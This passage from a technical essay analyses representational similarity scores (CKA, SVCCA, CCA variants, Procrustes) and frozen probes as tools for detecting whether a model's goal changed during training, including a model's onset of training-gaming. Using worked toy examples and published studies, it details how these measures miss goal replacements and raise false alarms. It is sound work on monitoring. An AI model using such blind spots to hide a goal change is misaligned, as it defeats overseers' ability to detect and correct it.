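CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ·vⱼ)² / √(Σᵢλᵢ² · Σⱼμⱼ²).

CKA's numerator multiplies each squared overlap, (uᵢ·vⱼ)², by λᵢμⱼ, while the average squared correlation in plain CCA uses the same overlaps without those factors. A pattern with a tenth of another's variance at both checkpoints therefore has a hundredth of the other's weight in CKA's numerator.

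### A calculation by hand

Suppose a layer produces two numbers for each of four city names. Every column already averages zero, so the activations need no centring.

| Input | Early activations | Later activations |
|---|---|---|
| Lima | (2, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Oslo | (−2, 0) | (−2, 1) |
| Cairo | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Perth | (0, −1) | (0, −2) |

At each checkpoint, the two columns are at right angles, so they are already the singular directions. The early columns have squared lengths of 8 and 2, and the later ones 8 and 6. No single column accounts for 99% of the variance, so SVCCA keeps both columns at each checkpoint.

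The first column is the same at both checkpoints, so ρ₁ = 1. The second column changes from (0, 0, 1, −1) to (1, 1, 0, −2). The dot product of these two vectors is 2, so ρ₂ = 2/√(2 × 6) ≈ 0.58. The SVCCA score is the average of ρ₁ and ρ₂, about 0.79. Projection-weighted CCA, with weights from the early checkpoint, weights each column in proportion to its length. The lengths are √8 and √2, so the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and the score is about 0.86.

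For CKA, the dot products between inputs are as follows.

| Pair | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Lima with itself | 4 | 5 |
| Oslo with itself | 4 | 5 |
| Cairo with itself | 1 | 0 |
| Perth with itself | 1 | 4 |
| Lima and Oslo | −4 | −3 |
| Lima and Perth | 0 | −2 |
| Oslo and Perth | 0 | −2 |
| Cairo and Perth | −1 | 0 |

The two remaining pairs, Lima–Cairo and Oslo–Cairo, have dot products of 0 at both checkpoints. Each pair of different cities appears twice in the full table. Multiplying each early entry by the matching late entry and adding the products gives 20 + 20 + 0 + 4 + 2 × 12 = 68. The early table has length √68 and the late table has length 10, so CKA is 68/(10√68) ≈ 0.82.

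The three scores are close here, but the column that changed contributes differently to each. It accounts for half of the SVCCA average, a third of the projection-weighted average, and only 4 of the 68 in CKA's numerator.

### What each score ignores

A score is invariant to a change if making that change to either set of activations never alters the score. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) points out that a score can't distinguish two representations if a change it is invariant to turns one into the other. The table combines that survey with the analysis by Kornblith and colleagues.

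| Change | CCA | SVCCA | Projection-weighted CCA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the same vector to every input | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |
| Rotation | Ignores | Ignores | Can register | Ignores |
| Multiplying everything by one positive number | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |
| Any invertible linear map | Ignores | Ignores only if it keeps the same directions | Can register | Can register |

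Rotating a checkpoint's representation can change the projection-weighted CCA score only if that checkpoint supplies the weights. Changing the other checkpoint's coordinates affects neither the correlations nor the weights.

The CCA step of SVCCA is invariant to every affine map (an invertible linear map plus a shift), but the full method is not. Before that step, SVCCA keeps only the top directions that together explain 99% of the variance, and stretching the representation can change which directions those are. Raghu and colleagues nevertheless describe SVCCA as invariant to every affine map, and Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeat this in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*.

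In the city example, stretching the activations can lower CKA a lot without changing SVCCA. Suppose the later checkpoint's activations were the early ones with the second number multiplied by 4, so that Cairo became (0, 4) and Perth (0, −4). Both canonical correlations would be 1, so SVCCA would be 1 too. CKA would fall to 128/272, or about 0.47, because Cairo and Perth would now dominate the table of similarities.

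The better answer depends on whether the stretch matters to the network. Raghu and colleagues had good reason to want a score that ignores invertible linear maps, because the next linear layer can undo them. Kornblith and colleagues objected on two grounds.

Their mathematical objection applies when the layer is at least as wide as the number of inputs and no input's activations are a weighted sum of the others'. Some invertible matrix then turns X into any other matrix of activations that meets the same conditions. A score that no invertible linear map changes is therefore the same for all of them.

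CCA typically gives a perfect match between any two checkpoints when the layer is at least n − 1 numbers wide, where n is the number of inputs. Weighted sums of each centred matrix's columns can then produce every pattern over the inputs that averages zero, so every pattern at one checkpoint has an exact counterpart at the other. If the city example had only three cities, both correlations would be 1 for almost any later activations. With 600 prompts and a layer 4,096 numbers wide, CCA would typically give 1 even if somebody had shuffled the prompts for one checkpoint.

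SVCCA avoids the problem if the 99% rule leaves far fewer directions than inputs. The theorem doesn't apply to CKA, but Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) showed in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* that the standard estimate of CKA can also be far too high when there are few inputs.

The other objection is that scale carries information. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching a layer's activations changes how the network learns even when it doesn't change what the network can compute. Kornblith and colleagues also found that networks trained from different random starting weights tend to have similar high-variance directions. A score that ignores all stretching gives a match in these directions the same weight as a match in low-variance ones.

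### Matching layers across networks

Kornblith and colleagues proposed testing similarity scores on networks that have the same architecture but were trained from different random starting weights. When a layer in one network is compared with every layer in another, a good score should be highest for the layer at the same depth.

Kornblith and colleagues ran the test on ten image classifiers with ten layers each and on the encoders of ten transformers trained to translate English into German. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, repeated it on five copies each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. The table gives the percentage of layers matched correctly using each score. The ranges for the translation models cover four places within each layer where Kornblith and colleagues recorded activations.

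| Networks | SVCCA | Projection-weighted CCA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 9.9 | 11.1 | 99.3 |
| Translation models | 75.9–89.5 | 87.0–96.1 | 73.6–95.6 |
| GPT-2 small | 50 | Not tested | 69 |
| GPT-2 medium | 44 | Not tested | 61 |

On the image classifiers, SVCCA did about as well as guessing, and changing its 99% variance threshold didn't help. This result is a large part of why CKA is well regarded. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) says that CKA has largely superseded SVCCA for comparing networks with different starting weights because it identifies matching layers more reliably.

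The evidence from transformers is much more even. On the translation models, linear CKA beat SVCCA at two of the four recording points and lost at the other two, while projection-weighted CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four. On GPT-2, CKA was clearly better than SVCCA but still mismatched about a third or more of the layers. Leask and colleagues did better by comparing angles to anchor inputs, as anchor-based probes do, matching 87% of layers in GPT-2 small and 78% in GPT-2 medium.

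Success on this test is only indirect evidence that a score can track a model through training. The test depends only on which of several layers scores as most similar, so a score can pass even if its value means little. Researchers comparing checkpoints already know which layers correspond and need to know how much a drop from, say, 0.95 to 0.90 matters. The test also compares separately trained networks, and it doesn't show whether a score responds when one feature of a network changes.

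The choice of score can also change how large a difference appears. *Erased, but Not Gone* used both scores to compare unlearned models, whose training was meant to remove particular knowledge, with a model retrained without it. The unlearned models looked more similar to the retrained one under SVCCA than under CKA, so a cutoff chosen for one score can't simply be reused for the other.

### Early findings about training

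Researchers used these scores to study training long before anyone proposed using them to look for goals. Raghu and colleagues saved copies of image classifiers throughout training and compared every layer of each copy with every layer of the finished network. Lower layers, which are closer to the input, generally reached their final form first, although the very top layers were an exception. Based on this, they tried freezing the layers (no longer updating them) one after another from the bottom up during training, which saved computation and seemed to make the networks slightly better on new images.

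Morcos and colleagues found the same bottom-up order in recurrent language models. In a deeper model, the pattern changed noticeably when they used the unweighted mean of the correlations instead of the weighted mean, so a claim about which layers settled first can depend on the choice of score. *Tending Towards Stability* (2024) used CKA to track how layers converge in Pythia language models of different sizes.

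These convergence studies all compare earlier checkpoints with the final one. The score must reach 1 by the end, because the last comparison is between the final checkpoint and itself. A curve that flattens near 1 shows that the layer changed little in the last stretch of training, but the layer might start changing again if training continued. A better test of whether a goal crystallized would be to compare later checkpoints with the one at which the model started training-gaming, if anyone could identify it.

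Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, compared a language model's layers during training with those of other models, including one trained to label parts of speech. The language model learned parts of speech earlier than topic, and its recurrent layers became more similar to the labelling model's as training went on. Comparing with a model trained for a known task gives the similarity score some connection to a particular property, which comparing two checkpoints of one model doesn't. But to test for a goal this way, researchers would need a second model that they already knew had that goal.

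### What the invariances mean for a claim that something moved

If two checkpoints have a CKA of 1 on a chosen set of inputs, a shift, a rotation and a uniform change of scale can turn one checkpoint's activations on those inputs into the other's. Something relevant to the goal could still have changed.

CKA and SVCCA ignore constant shifts in activations, which prevents many false alarms, such as those from narrow fine-tuning that moves all activations towards the subject of its training data. But Wang and colleagues made Gemma 3 12B describe itself as risk-seeking by adding one constant vector to its activations. At the layer where they added it, CKA and SVCCA between the original and shifted activations would both be exactly 1. Later layers might show a difference because they respond nonlinearly to the shift. A frozen probe could detect the shift directly through a change in its operating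 point.

SVCCA and CKA ignore rotations, which suits the residual stream of a transformer because later weights can undo them. But the scores don't show whether the later weights have done so. In the toy model with the paperclip and staple plans, both scores are 1 after the first two numbers swap places, whether or not the readout changes to match. They are also 1 when only the readout changes.

Later weights can't in general undo a rotation that mixes the hidden units in the feed-forward part of a transformer. If training rotated those units, it would probably change what the network computes, but neither SVCCA nor CKA would fall, because both ignore rotation. Inside an attention head, later weights can undo any invertible map of the values, including a stretch, so CKA could fall a long way even though the model still computed exactly the same thing.

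Uniform scaling is a smaller concern, but it can still matter. A transformer's normalisation removes a change of scale before the next layer processes the residual stream. But that layer then adds its output to the stream, and if the stream has doubled in size, the output makes up a smaller share of the total. The score stays at 1 when only the scale changes, so a researcher who wants to detect such a change has to record the length of the activations separately.

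When CKA falls below 1, some change outside these categories has occurred, but the score doesn't show what it was. The cause could be a new skill, a change in how strongly the layer represents the topic, or the replacement of a goal feature. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), which used CKA to compare small language models trained on artificial grammars, notes that high scores likewise don't identify the features that two models share. Because CKA weights patterns by their variance, a change in a small goal feature would lower the score much less than a similar change in a large feature unrelated to the goal.

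## When similarity scores mislead in both directions

CKA and SVCCA can stay high when a model's goal changes and fall sharply when it doesn't. In the toy model with the paperclip and staple plans, replacing the paperclips pattern with the staples pattern changes the goal but leaves linear CKA at 0.998. Adding a large feature to the layer that the readout doesn't use lowers CKA to 0.24 without changing the goal.

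| Change | Linear CKA | SVCCA, keeping 99% of variance | SVCCA, keeping 95% of variance | Has the goal changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Shift | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Rotation | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Replacement | 0.998 | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
| New feature | 0.24 | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| Readout change | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

SVCCA gives the replacement and the new feature the same score as each other, whichever cut the researcher uses.

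### Why replacing a small feature barely lowers CKA

Suppose a layer's activations at the early checkpoint are made up of uncorrelated features in directions at right angles to each other, and feature i has variance λᵢ. Training replaces the goal feature, whose variance is λ_g, with a pattern of the same variance that is uncorrelated with all the old features. Nothing else changes. CKA's numerator adds up the products of matching variances, so it loses only the term λ_g². The denominator stays the same because the variances do. Therefore

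CKA = 1 − λ_g² / Σᵢλᵢ².

In the toy example, the topic has a variance of 1 and the goal feature has a variance of 0.04. The goal feature accounts for 3.8% of the total variance, but replacing it lowers CKA by 0.0016/1.0016, or about 0.16%.

For larger layers, the formula is easier to apply when written in terms of the effective number of dimensions, D = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ². D equals m when m features have equal variance and is close to 1 when one feature dominates. Replacing a goal feature that accounts for a share p of the variance lowers CKA by D·p². With 20 effective dimensions, CKA falls by 0.002 if the feature has 1% of the variance and by 0.05 if it has 5%.

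A single high-variance feature can hide changes in almost all the others from CKA. If one feature accounts for 90% of the variance and 100 others account for 0.1% each, replacing all 100 lowers CKA by about 0.0001. The extreme coordinates that Elhage and colleagues found in the residual stream could have this effect if their values vary a lot between inputs.

SVCCA's score for the replacement depends on how much variance it keeps. The topic accounts for 96.2% of the variance, so keeping 95% drops the goal feature and gives a score of 1. Keeping 99% retains both features, and their correlations of 1 and 0 average to 0.5. The drop is this large only because there are two features. If SVCCA kept 200 directions, replacing one would lower the score by 0.005.

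The new feature also scores 0.5 with a 99% cut, but for a different reason. The staples pattern and the topic now account for 99.2% of the later checkpoint's variance, so SVCCA drops the paperclips pattern from that checkpoint, even though the pattern's size hasn't changed.

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, also found by experiment that similarity scores favor large features. They started with random noise and adjusted it step by step to raise its similarity score with recordings from monkeys' brains. The largest component of the recordings emerged in the noise first. With CKA, a second, smaller component emerged only once the score was high. On one dataset, the adjusted noise reached a CKA close to 1, but a decoder couldn't read the task variable from it as well as from the real recordings.

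The smaller component emerged much earlier when Cloos and colleagues used a score based on orthogonal Procrustes, the rotation-only map from realignment. One version applies this map to one set of activations, then takes the cosine between the two sets. Replacing the goal feature lowers this score by p, the feature's share of the variance, which is more than CKA's drop of D·p² whenever p is below 1/D. In the toy example, this replacement lowers the score to 0.96, but adding the harmless new feature lowers it to 0.45, so Procrustes also ranks the two changes in the wrong order.

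### A real update that CKA hardly registered

Shire and Kim tested frozen harmfulness probes on updated models and computed linear CKA at each layer for ten of their comparisons. Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, CKA was at least 0.993 at every layer. Yet at the layer where the probe worked best, its false-positive rate (the share of benign prompts it flagged) rose by a factor of 3.2 (2.5 to 4.7 in 95% of random re-splits of the prompts). The false-positive rate changed by at least a factor of two, up or down, at 14 of the 17 layers they evaluated.

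CKA was only slightly lower for the Mistral update in which the false-positive rate rose from about 1% to 15%, with a minimum of 0.918 across layers. It never fell below 0.855 in any of the ten comparisons. An alarm threshold of 0.95 would have caught the Mistral update but missed the Llama one.

Small variance along the probe's direction is one possible explanation. Another is a shift shared by all inputs, which CKA ignores. The second is probably more important, because most of the movement Shire and Kim had to correct was a simple shift. A more accurate estimate of CKA would still miss such a shift.

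Some researchers consider this stability an advantage. *POUR* (2025), a paper on making models unlearn information, proves that slightly stretching the activations changes CKA only slightly. Ordinary training noise should therefore not look like a real change. For example, if a layer has two equally large features and training stretches one by 10%, CKA falls from 1 to about 0.996. That tolerance is reasonable for judging whether two networks are broadly alike, but it also makes CKA miss the replacement of a small goal feature.

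### Large features and unusual inputs

Adding a feature with variance ν in an unused direction, uncorrelated with the existing features, changes CKA to

√(Σλᵢ² / (Σλᵢ² + ν²)).

In the toy example, the new feature has a variance of 4, so CKA is √(1.0016/17.0016), or about 0.24. Adding a feature with large enough variance can bring CKA arbitrarily close to 0 while leaving the existing features unchanged.

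Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, faced this problem when training networks to solve a task differently from a reference network. If they had penalised CKA between the two, the new network could have copied the reference solution in some directions and still lowered the penalty by filling the others with activity irrelevant to the task. They instead penalised how well the new network's activity could linearly predict the reference network's, because extra activity can't lower that score.

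A researcher can apply the same idea to checkpoints by measuring how much of the early activations' variance the later activations predict. In the toy example, the share is 100% after the new feature arrives and 96% after the replacement, so this score at least ranks the two changes correctly. Qian and Pehlevan note that CCA would also have avoided their problem. SVCCA may not, because a large new feature can push an old one below the variance cutoff, as it does in the toy example.

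Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, analysed a different change, in which some inputs' activations all move the same distance in one direction and the rest stay where they were. They proved that as the distance grows, linear CKA between the original and altered activations approaches

(ρ / (1 − ρ)) · (‖m‖² / E‖x‖²) · √D.

Here ρ is the share of inputs that did not move, m is their average activation after centring, and E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the original activations. The limit does not depend on the direction of the movement.

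The formula also covers the case where only one input moves. If that input's activations originally had a typical length, the limit is √D/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs and 100 effective dimensions, the limit is about 0.001, even though 9,999 of the inputs haven't changed.

The limit doesn't show how far the inputs have to move, which depends on how many of them move. Suppose they move in an unused direction, and which ones move is unrelated to the existing features. With D = 100, CKA falls to about 0.71 when one input in 10,000 moves by 32 times the typical activation length. If 1% of the inputs move, 3.2 times the typical length is enough, and if 10% move, about 1.05 times is enough. A single input's activations would have to become very unusual to have this effect, but a model could lower CKA a lot just by learning to mark all prompts containing code.

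The movement needn't affect any later computation. Davari and colleagues show that if a flat boundary separates the two groups of inputs, the direction of movement can be chosen so that the same boundary still separates them with the same margins. A frozen probe or next layer whose weights are at right angles to the movement would compute exactly the same output for every input as before. Davari and colleagues also altered the representations in trained networks to raise or lower CKA, with little change in the networks' behavior. These are constructed cases, so they don't show how often ordinary training has this effect.

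A few inputs with extreme activations at both checkpoints can also keep CKA close to 1, however much the activations for other inputs change. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work which found that a few dominant inputs had made the later layers of large networks seem very similar to each other.

*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) limits the influence of extreme values before computing CKA by clipping each embedding at the 95th percentile of absolute feature values, then rescaling it to length 1. Rescaling stops one very long vector from dominating the score, but it doesn't help with the toy's new feature, which lengthens all four plans' activations equally. Because clipping acts on individual coordinates, it can also make the score change when training merely rotates the activations.

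### Too few inputs

Unrelated activations can have a high CKA when the layer is wide and the inputs are few. For two random matrices that each have N rows (inputs) and P columns (units), Murphy and colleagues' approximation of CKA simplifies to P/(P + N + 1). Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so replacing P with their effective number of dimensions gives a rough estimate.

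| Number of inputs | CKA of unrelated activations, 4,096 equally large dimensions | CKA of unrelated activations, 50 effective dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| 600 | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 | 0.005 |

For two related checkpoints with the same D, the standard estimate from n inputs is roughly a weighted average of the true CKA and 1, where the 1 has weight D/(D + n). If D is 300 and the true score is 0.50, 600 inputs give an estimate of about 0.67. Using few inputs therefore inflates the score and hides changes between the checkpoints.

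The bias comes from the diagonals of the two tables that CKA compares. Each diagonal entry is an input's dot product with itself, which is always positive, so the diagonals match to some extent even if the checkpoints have nothing in common. A debiased estimator, which Kornblith and colleagues adopted in an updated version of their paper, leaves out the diagonals and corrects the centring accordingly.

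Murphy and colleagues tested standard and debiased CKA by comparing image classifiers with MEG and fMRI recordings of people's brains. They then shuffled the recordings so that each one was paired with the wrong image. Standard CKA was the same for shuffled and unshuffled MEG, and only slightly higher for unshuffled fMRI than for shuffled fMRI. Debiased CKA was slightly positive for unshuffled fMRI and zero in the other three cases. Shuffling one checkpoint's inputs would be an easy way to find out how much of a CKA score comes from this bias.

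*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) showed that even the debiased estimator is too low when researchers record only a sample of the neurons. If they record Q independently chosen neurons from each of two populations with D effective dimensions, the estimate is about 1/(1 + (D − 1)/Q) times the true CKA. With D = 300 and Q = 200, two perfectly aligned populations would score about 0.40. The paper's own estimator corrects for this but keeps a small bias, because CKA is a ratio and a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally biased.

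Anyone comparing two checkpoints can avoid the problem with sampled neurons by recording the whole layer. A more basic limit is that debiasing improves the estimate of CKA without changing what CKA measures, so the replacement in the toy example would score 0.998 even with unlimited inputs.

### Testing the scores against what networks do

A useful score should respond to changes that affect what a network can do, but not to other changes. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, call these requirements sensitivity and specificity. They tested CKA, projection-weighted CCA and the Procrustes distance, mostly on versions of the language model BERT.

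The specificity test compared pairs of BERT models that differed only in the random seed used for pretraining. According to projection-weighted CCA, layer 7 in one model was further from layer 7 in the other than from any layer in its own model. CKA did better, giving the two layer 7s a higher similarity score than it gave layer 7 and either layer 4 or layer 10 of the same model.

The results were reversed for sensitivity. Ding and colleagues deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer one at a time, starting with the smallest, and tracked how well a new linear probe could predict whether a film review was positive. They counted the damage as detected once the similarity score showed a bigger difference between the original and damaged layers than between models with different seeds.

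| Score | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then (initially 80%, chance is 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The CKA result depends partly on the baseline. Two checkpoints of one model are usually much more alike than two models with different seeds, so researchers tracking a single model could use a stricter threshold and detect damage sooner. To set that threshold, they would need to measure how much the score varies when nothing important has changed.

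Ding and colleagues then ran a larger set of tests. In each one, they chose the representation or model that performed best on some task as a reference and computed its distance from all the others. They checked whether those further from the reference also differed more from it in performance. The figures below are rank correlations, so 1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly. They couldn't use projection-weighted CCA on the image classifiers because there were fewer inputs than dimensions.

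| What varied | Performance measured | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT pretraining seed and layer | Probe accuracy, question answering | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| BERT pretraining seed and layer | Probe accuracy, sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| BERT pretraining seed and deleted components | Probe accuracy, sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| BERT fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
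| BERT pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| BERT pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Image classifier seed and layer | Probe accuracy, CIFAR-100 | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| Image classifier seed and layer | Probe accuracy, house numbers | 0.363 | 0.372 | – |
| Image classifier seed | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.060 | 0.041 | – |

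CKA did best when the layer varied, and projection-weighted CCA did best when components were deleted or the fine-tuning seed varied. Procrustes was usually close to the best measure, so Ding and colleagues recommend it as a starting point.

The test closest to the question about goals used 100 models fine-tuned from the same BERT model with different seeds. They performed almost equally well on ordinary examples, but their accuracy on the misleading pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Ding and colleagues computed the similarity scores on ordinary examples only, so correlations of about 0.5 suggest that an internal comparison can pick up differences that matter only on other inputs. But when the pretraining seed varied as well, no score had a correlation above 0.25. A moderate correlation across 100 models is also weak evidence about any one pair of models.

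Later tests haven't found one score that is consistently best. According to the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, one group found that a measure called GULP tracked function better than CKA or the CCA scores, and another measure, RTD, did better than CKA elsewhere.

There is no general cutoff for a good score either. Cloos and colleagues measured how high each of six scores had to be before a decoder could recover 90% of the task information in one set of brain recordings. The thresholds ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, and the threshold for a single score varied between datasets. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) likewise finds CKA's values hard to interpret compared with model stitching, which joins the first part of one network to the last part of another and measures how well the combined network performs.

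Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, are more optimistic. They study networks that solve a hard task with no spare capacity. They prove that if two such networks match up to a linear map at two neighbouring layers, their individual units must also match, apart from scale in some cases. Strict and lenient scores should then largely agree. But the theorem covers only the units that the task forces a network to use. If a paperclip-maximizer and a staple-maximizer earn the same reward in training, the task doesn't force the network to have one goal rather than the other, so the theorem offers little reassurance about goals that training doesn't determine.

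### Two recent disagreements between measures

*Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, 2026) compared CKA with a more direct measure. Wu trained a 48-layer language model on word inflection in seven languages, one after another, using three methods. The first updated only a lookup table of short token sequences, the second kept training one LoRA adapter, and the third trained a new adapter for each language and merged it into the model. Wu then recorded activations just before the final output step, on maths and coding problems that weren't part of the training.

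Direct drift is the root-mean-square length of the change in activations, as a percentage of the original root-mean-square length.

| Method | Direct drift, maths | CKA, maths | Direct drift, code | CKA, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 26% | 0.627 | 15% | 0.986 |
| One adapter throughout | 97% | 0.366 | 39% | 0.896 |
| New adapter each time | 64% | 0.127 | 35% | 0.913 |

Direct drift and CKA rank the methods in the same order on code, but on maths they disagree about which kind of adapter changed the model more. Wu prefers direct drift because CKA ignores rotations and changes of scale. The final output step stayed fixed during training, so either change just before that step alters the model's output.

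Uneven drift may be another reason for the disagreement. Davari and colleagues' theorem implies that CKA can fall a long way when some inputs move much further than others. With one adapter throughout, the typical maths problem moved by 98% and the problem at the 95th percentile by 105%, so nearly all of them moved about equally far. With a new adapter each time, the figures were 53% and 114%. Uneven drift might also explain why the lookup table's CKA was as low as 0.627 on maths, where the typical problem moved by only 13% but the problem at the 95th percentile moved by 58%.

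Direct drift agreed better with the size of the change in the model's loss on the maths solutions, but this is weak evidence because it comes from only three methods with one training run each. Direct drift also raises false alarms. In the toy example, it is 141% for the harmless swap of coordinates and 196% for the unused new feature, but only 28% for the replacement that changes the goal.

Similarity scores can also differ between raw activations and the features that researchers extract from them. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and used cosine similarity, not CKA, to compare activations before and after. Chopra also passed both sets of activations through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The autoencoder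 came from the original model and stayed fixed.

After fine-tuning on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the raw activations at layer 22 had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the originals, but the sparse features had a similarity of only 0.557. After training on refusals, the similarity was 0.980 for the raw activations and 0.707 for the sparse features. Chopra concludes that stable raw activations can hide considerable changes in a model's features.

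A cosine of 0.960 is a bigger change than it sounds, because it corresponds to an angle of about 16°. If the vectors' lengths stay the same, the change is about 28% as long as the original vector. A fixed autoencoder also shares some of the weaknesses of a frozen probe. Each of its features switches on above a set threshold, so a shift or a small rotation can switch many of them on or off even if the model still encodes the same things. A baseline of random changes of the same size would help show how much of the fall in feature similarity is due to this switching.

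### Choosing what to compare

To stop large irrelevant features from dominating the score, a researcher could project both checkpoints' activations onto the direction of a probe fitted at the early checkpoint. With a single direction, linear CKA becomes the squared correlation between the frozen probe's scores at the two checkpoints. In the toy example, it is correctly 0 after the replacement and correctly 1 after the new feature arrives. But it is also 0 after the harmless swap, because fixing the direction removes CKA's invariance to rotation. Fitting the probe also requires labels, which similarity scores were meant to avoid.

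Researchers can also choose the inputs more carefully. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) compares models fine-tuned to translate from English into different languages. At layer 36, CKA between these models was often above 0.95 on the English text but sometimes below 0.20 on the translations. Someone who looked only at the English text would have concluded that the models were nearly identical.

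Inputs for testing a goal should differ in whether they serve it and be alike in other respects. Suppose the researcher replaces the toy's four plans with four that all concern factories. One makes both products, one only paperclips, one only staples and one neither. The topic no longer varies, so it doesn't affect CKA, which falls to 0 when staples replace paperclips as the goal. The set has to include plans that make only one of the products. The toy's two original factory plans make either both or neither, so they couldn't have distinguished the two goals.

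CKA can still give false alarms with better inputs. On the four factory plans, it falls to only 0.01 after the unused staples feature is added, because the topic no longer raises the score. Measuring how well the later activations predict the early ones avoids this false alarm. On the same plans, that score is 1 after the feature is added and 0 after the replacement.

Because each score can mislead in its own way, some studies report several. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) uses both cosine similarity and CKA, since a pure rotation lowers the first but not the second. It treats a low CKA as definitive evidence that the relations between inputs have fundamentally changed, which is too strong if a few inputs or one new feature can cause a low score. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) adds Procrustes and a causal test that copies activations from one run of the model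 into another.

The toy example suggests how much a combination of similarity scores can reveal. The table adds two cases. The first is the earlier variant of the replacement with a weak record of paperclips, (t, 0.2u, 0.1s). In the second, the first two coordinates swap, the readout changes to match, and an unused staples feature of moderate size appears, giving (0.2s, t, 0.4u).

| Change | CKA, original plans | Early goal direction only, original plans | CKA, factory plans | Later predict early, factory plans | Has the goal changed? |
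|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| New feature | 0.24 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | No |
| Replacement | 0.998 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Replacement with a weak record | 0.999 | 0 | 0.24 | 1 | Yes |
| Rotation with a moderate new feature | 0.987 | 0 | 0.24 | 1 | No |

Together, the four scores distinguish the first three changes but hardly distinguish the last two, although only one of those changed the goal. On the factory plans, both of these changes leave the layer with a staples pattern twice as large as its paperclips pattern, so any score that ignores shifts, rotations and uniform scaling must give the same result for both. The goals differ because one readout uses the staples pattern and the other uses the paperclips pattern.

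## Representation, use and behaviour can change separately

Frozen probes and similarity scores don't measure how later weights use a layer's activations, so they can miss a change of goal. In trained networks, researchers have found representations that kept changing after behaviour had stabilised, and others that stayed readable while the model's use of them changed.

### Behaviour changes fast and representations slowly

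Luo and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial language, so they knew exactly what the models had to represent. Each sentence starts as one of 24 symbols. A rule replaces the symbol with a pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those with a pair, and after four rounds the sentence has 16 tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol has six alternative rules at each level, and the six pairs it can produce are synonyms because they stand for the same symbol. No pair stands for two symbols, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from the tokens to the symbols above them.

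The researchers pretrained the models on the full language, then fine-tuned them on sentences that used only three of the six rules for each symbol. This cut the number of possible sentences from about 11 trillion to 344 million. Fine-tuning introduced no new rules and did not explicitly penalise the omitted ones.

Luo and colleagues measured behaviour by having the models write sentences and counting how often they used deleted rules. They measured the representation by taking a sentence built from kept rules, replacing one of its pairs with a deleted synonym, and comparing the model's activations on the two versions just before the last token. A similarity score near 1 means that the model still represents the synonyms alike.

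They also trained linear probes to identify the symbol at a given place in the sentence's structure. At every checkpoint, they fitted new probes on sentences built only from kept rules and tested them on sentences that used a deleted rule at that place. Unlike ordinary refit probes, these couldn't learn a new way to recognise the deleted rules, so they succeeded only if the model still encoded those rules like the kept ones. Luo and colleagues reported the best layer's accuracy, which falls only when no layer passes this test.

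Early in fine-tuning, deleted rules fell from about half of all the rules the models used to almost none. The synonym score stayed close to 1 for orders of magnitude more steps before it began to fall. The models could still interpret the rules they no longer used until around that time, when they got worse at predicting how a sentence would continue if its earlier part contained deleted rules.

The time for behaviour to change was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and for the representation, to 1/η². With a learning rate ten times smaller, behaviour took ten times as many steps to change and the representation took a hundred times as many.

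Accumulated noise would produce this difference. With Adam, each update moves a weight by roughly η, however small the gradient. If the updates keep pointing the same way, the weight travels about ηt in t steps. If their signs are random, it travels only about η√t. Covering a distance r therefore takes about r/η steps when the updates agree and (r/η)² when their signs are random.

To check this explanation, Luo and colleagues changed the loss so that it ignored any wrong token once the model had made it unlikely enough. Training then stopped suppressing the deleted rules, but their representation still decayed on the same schedule. So noise in the updates caused the decay, rather than continued suppression.

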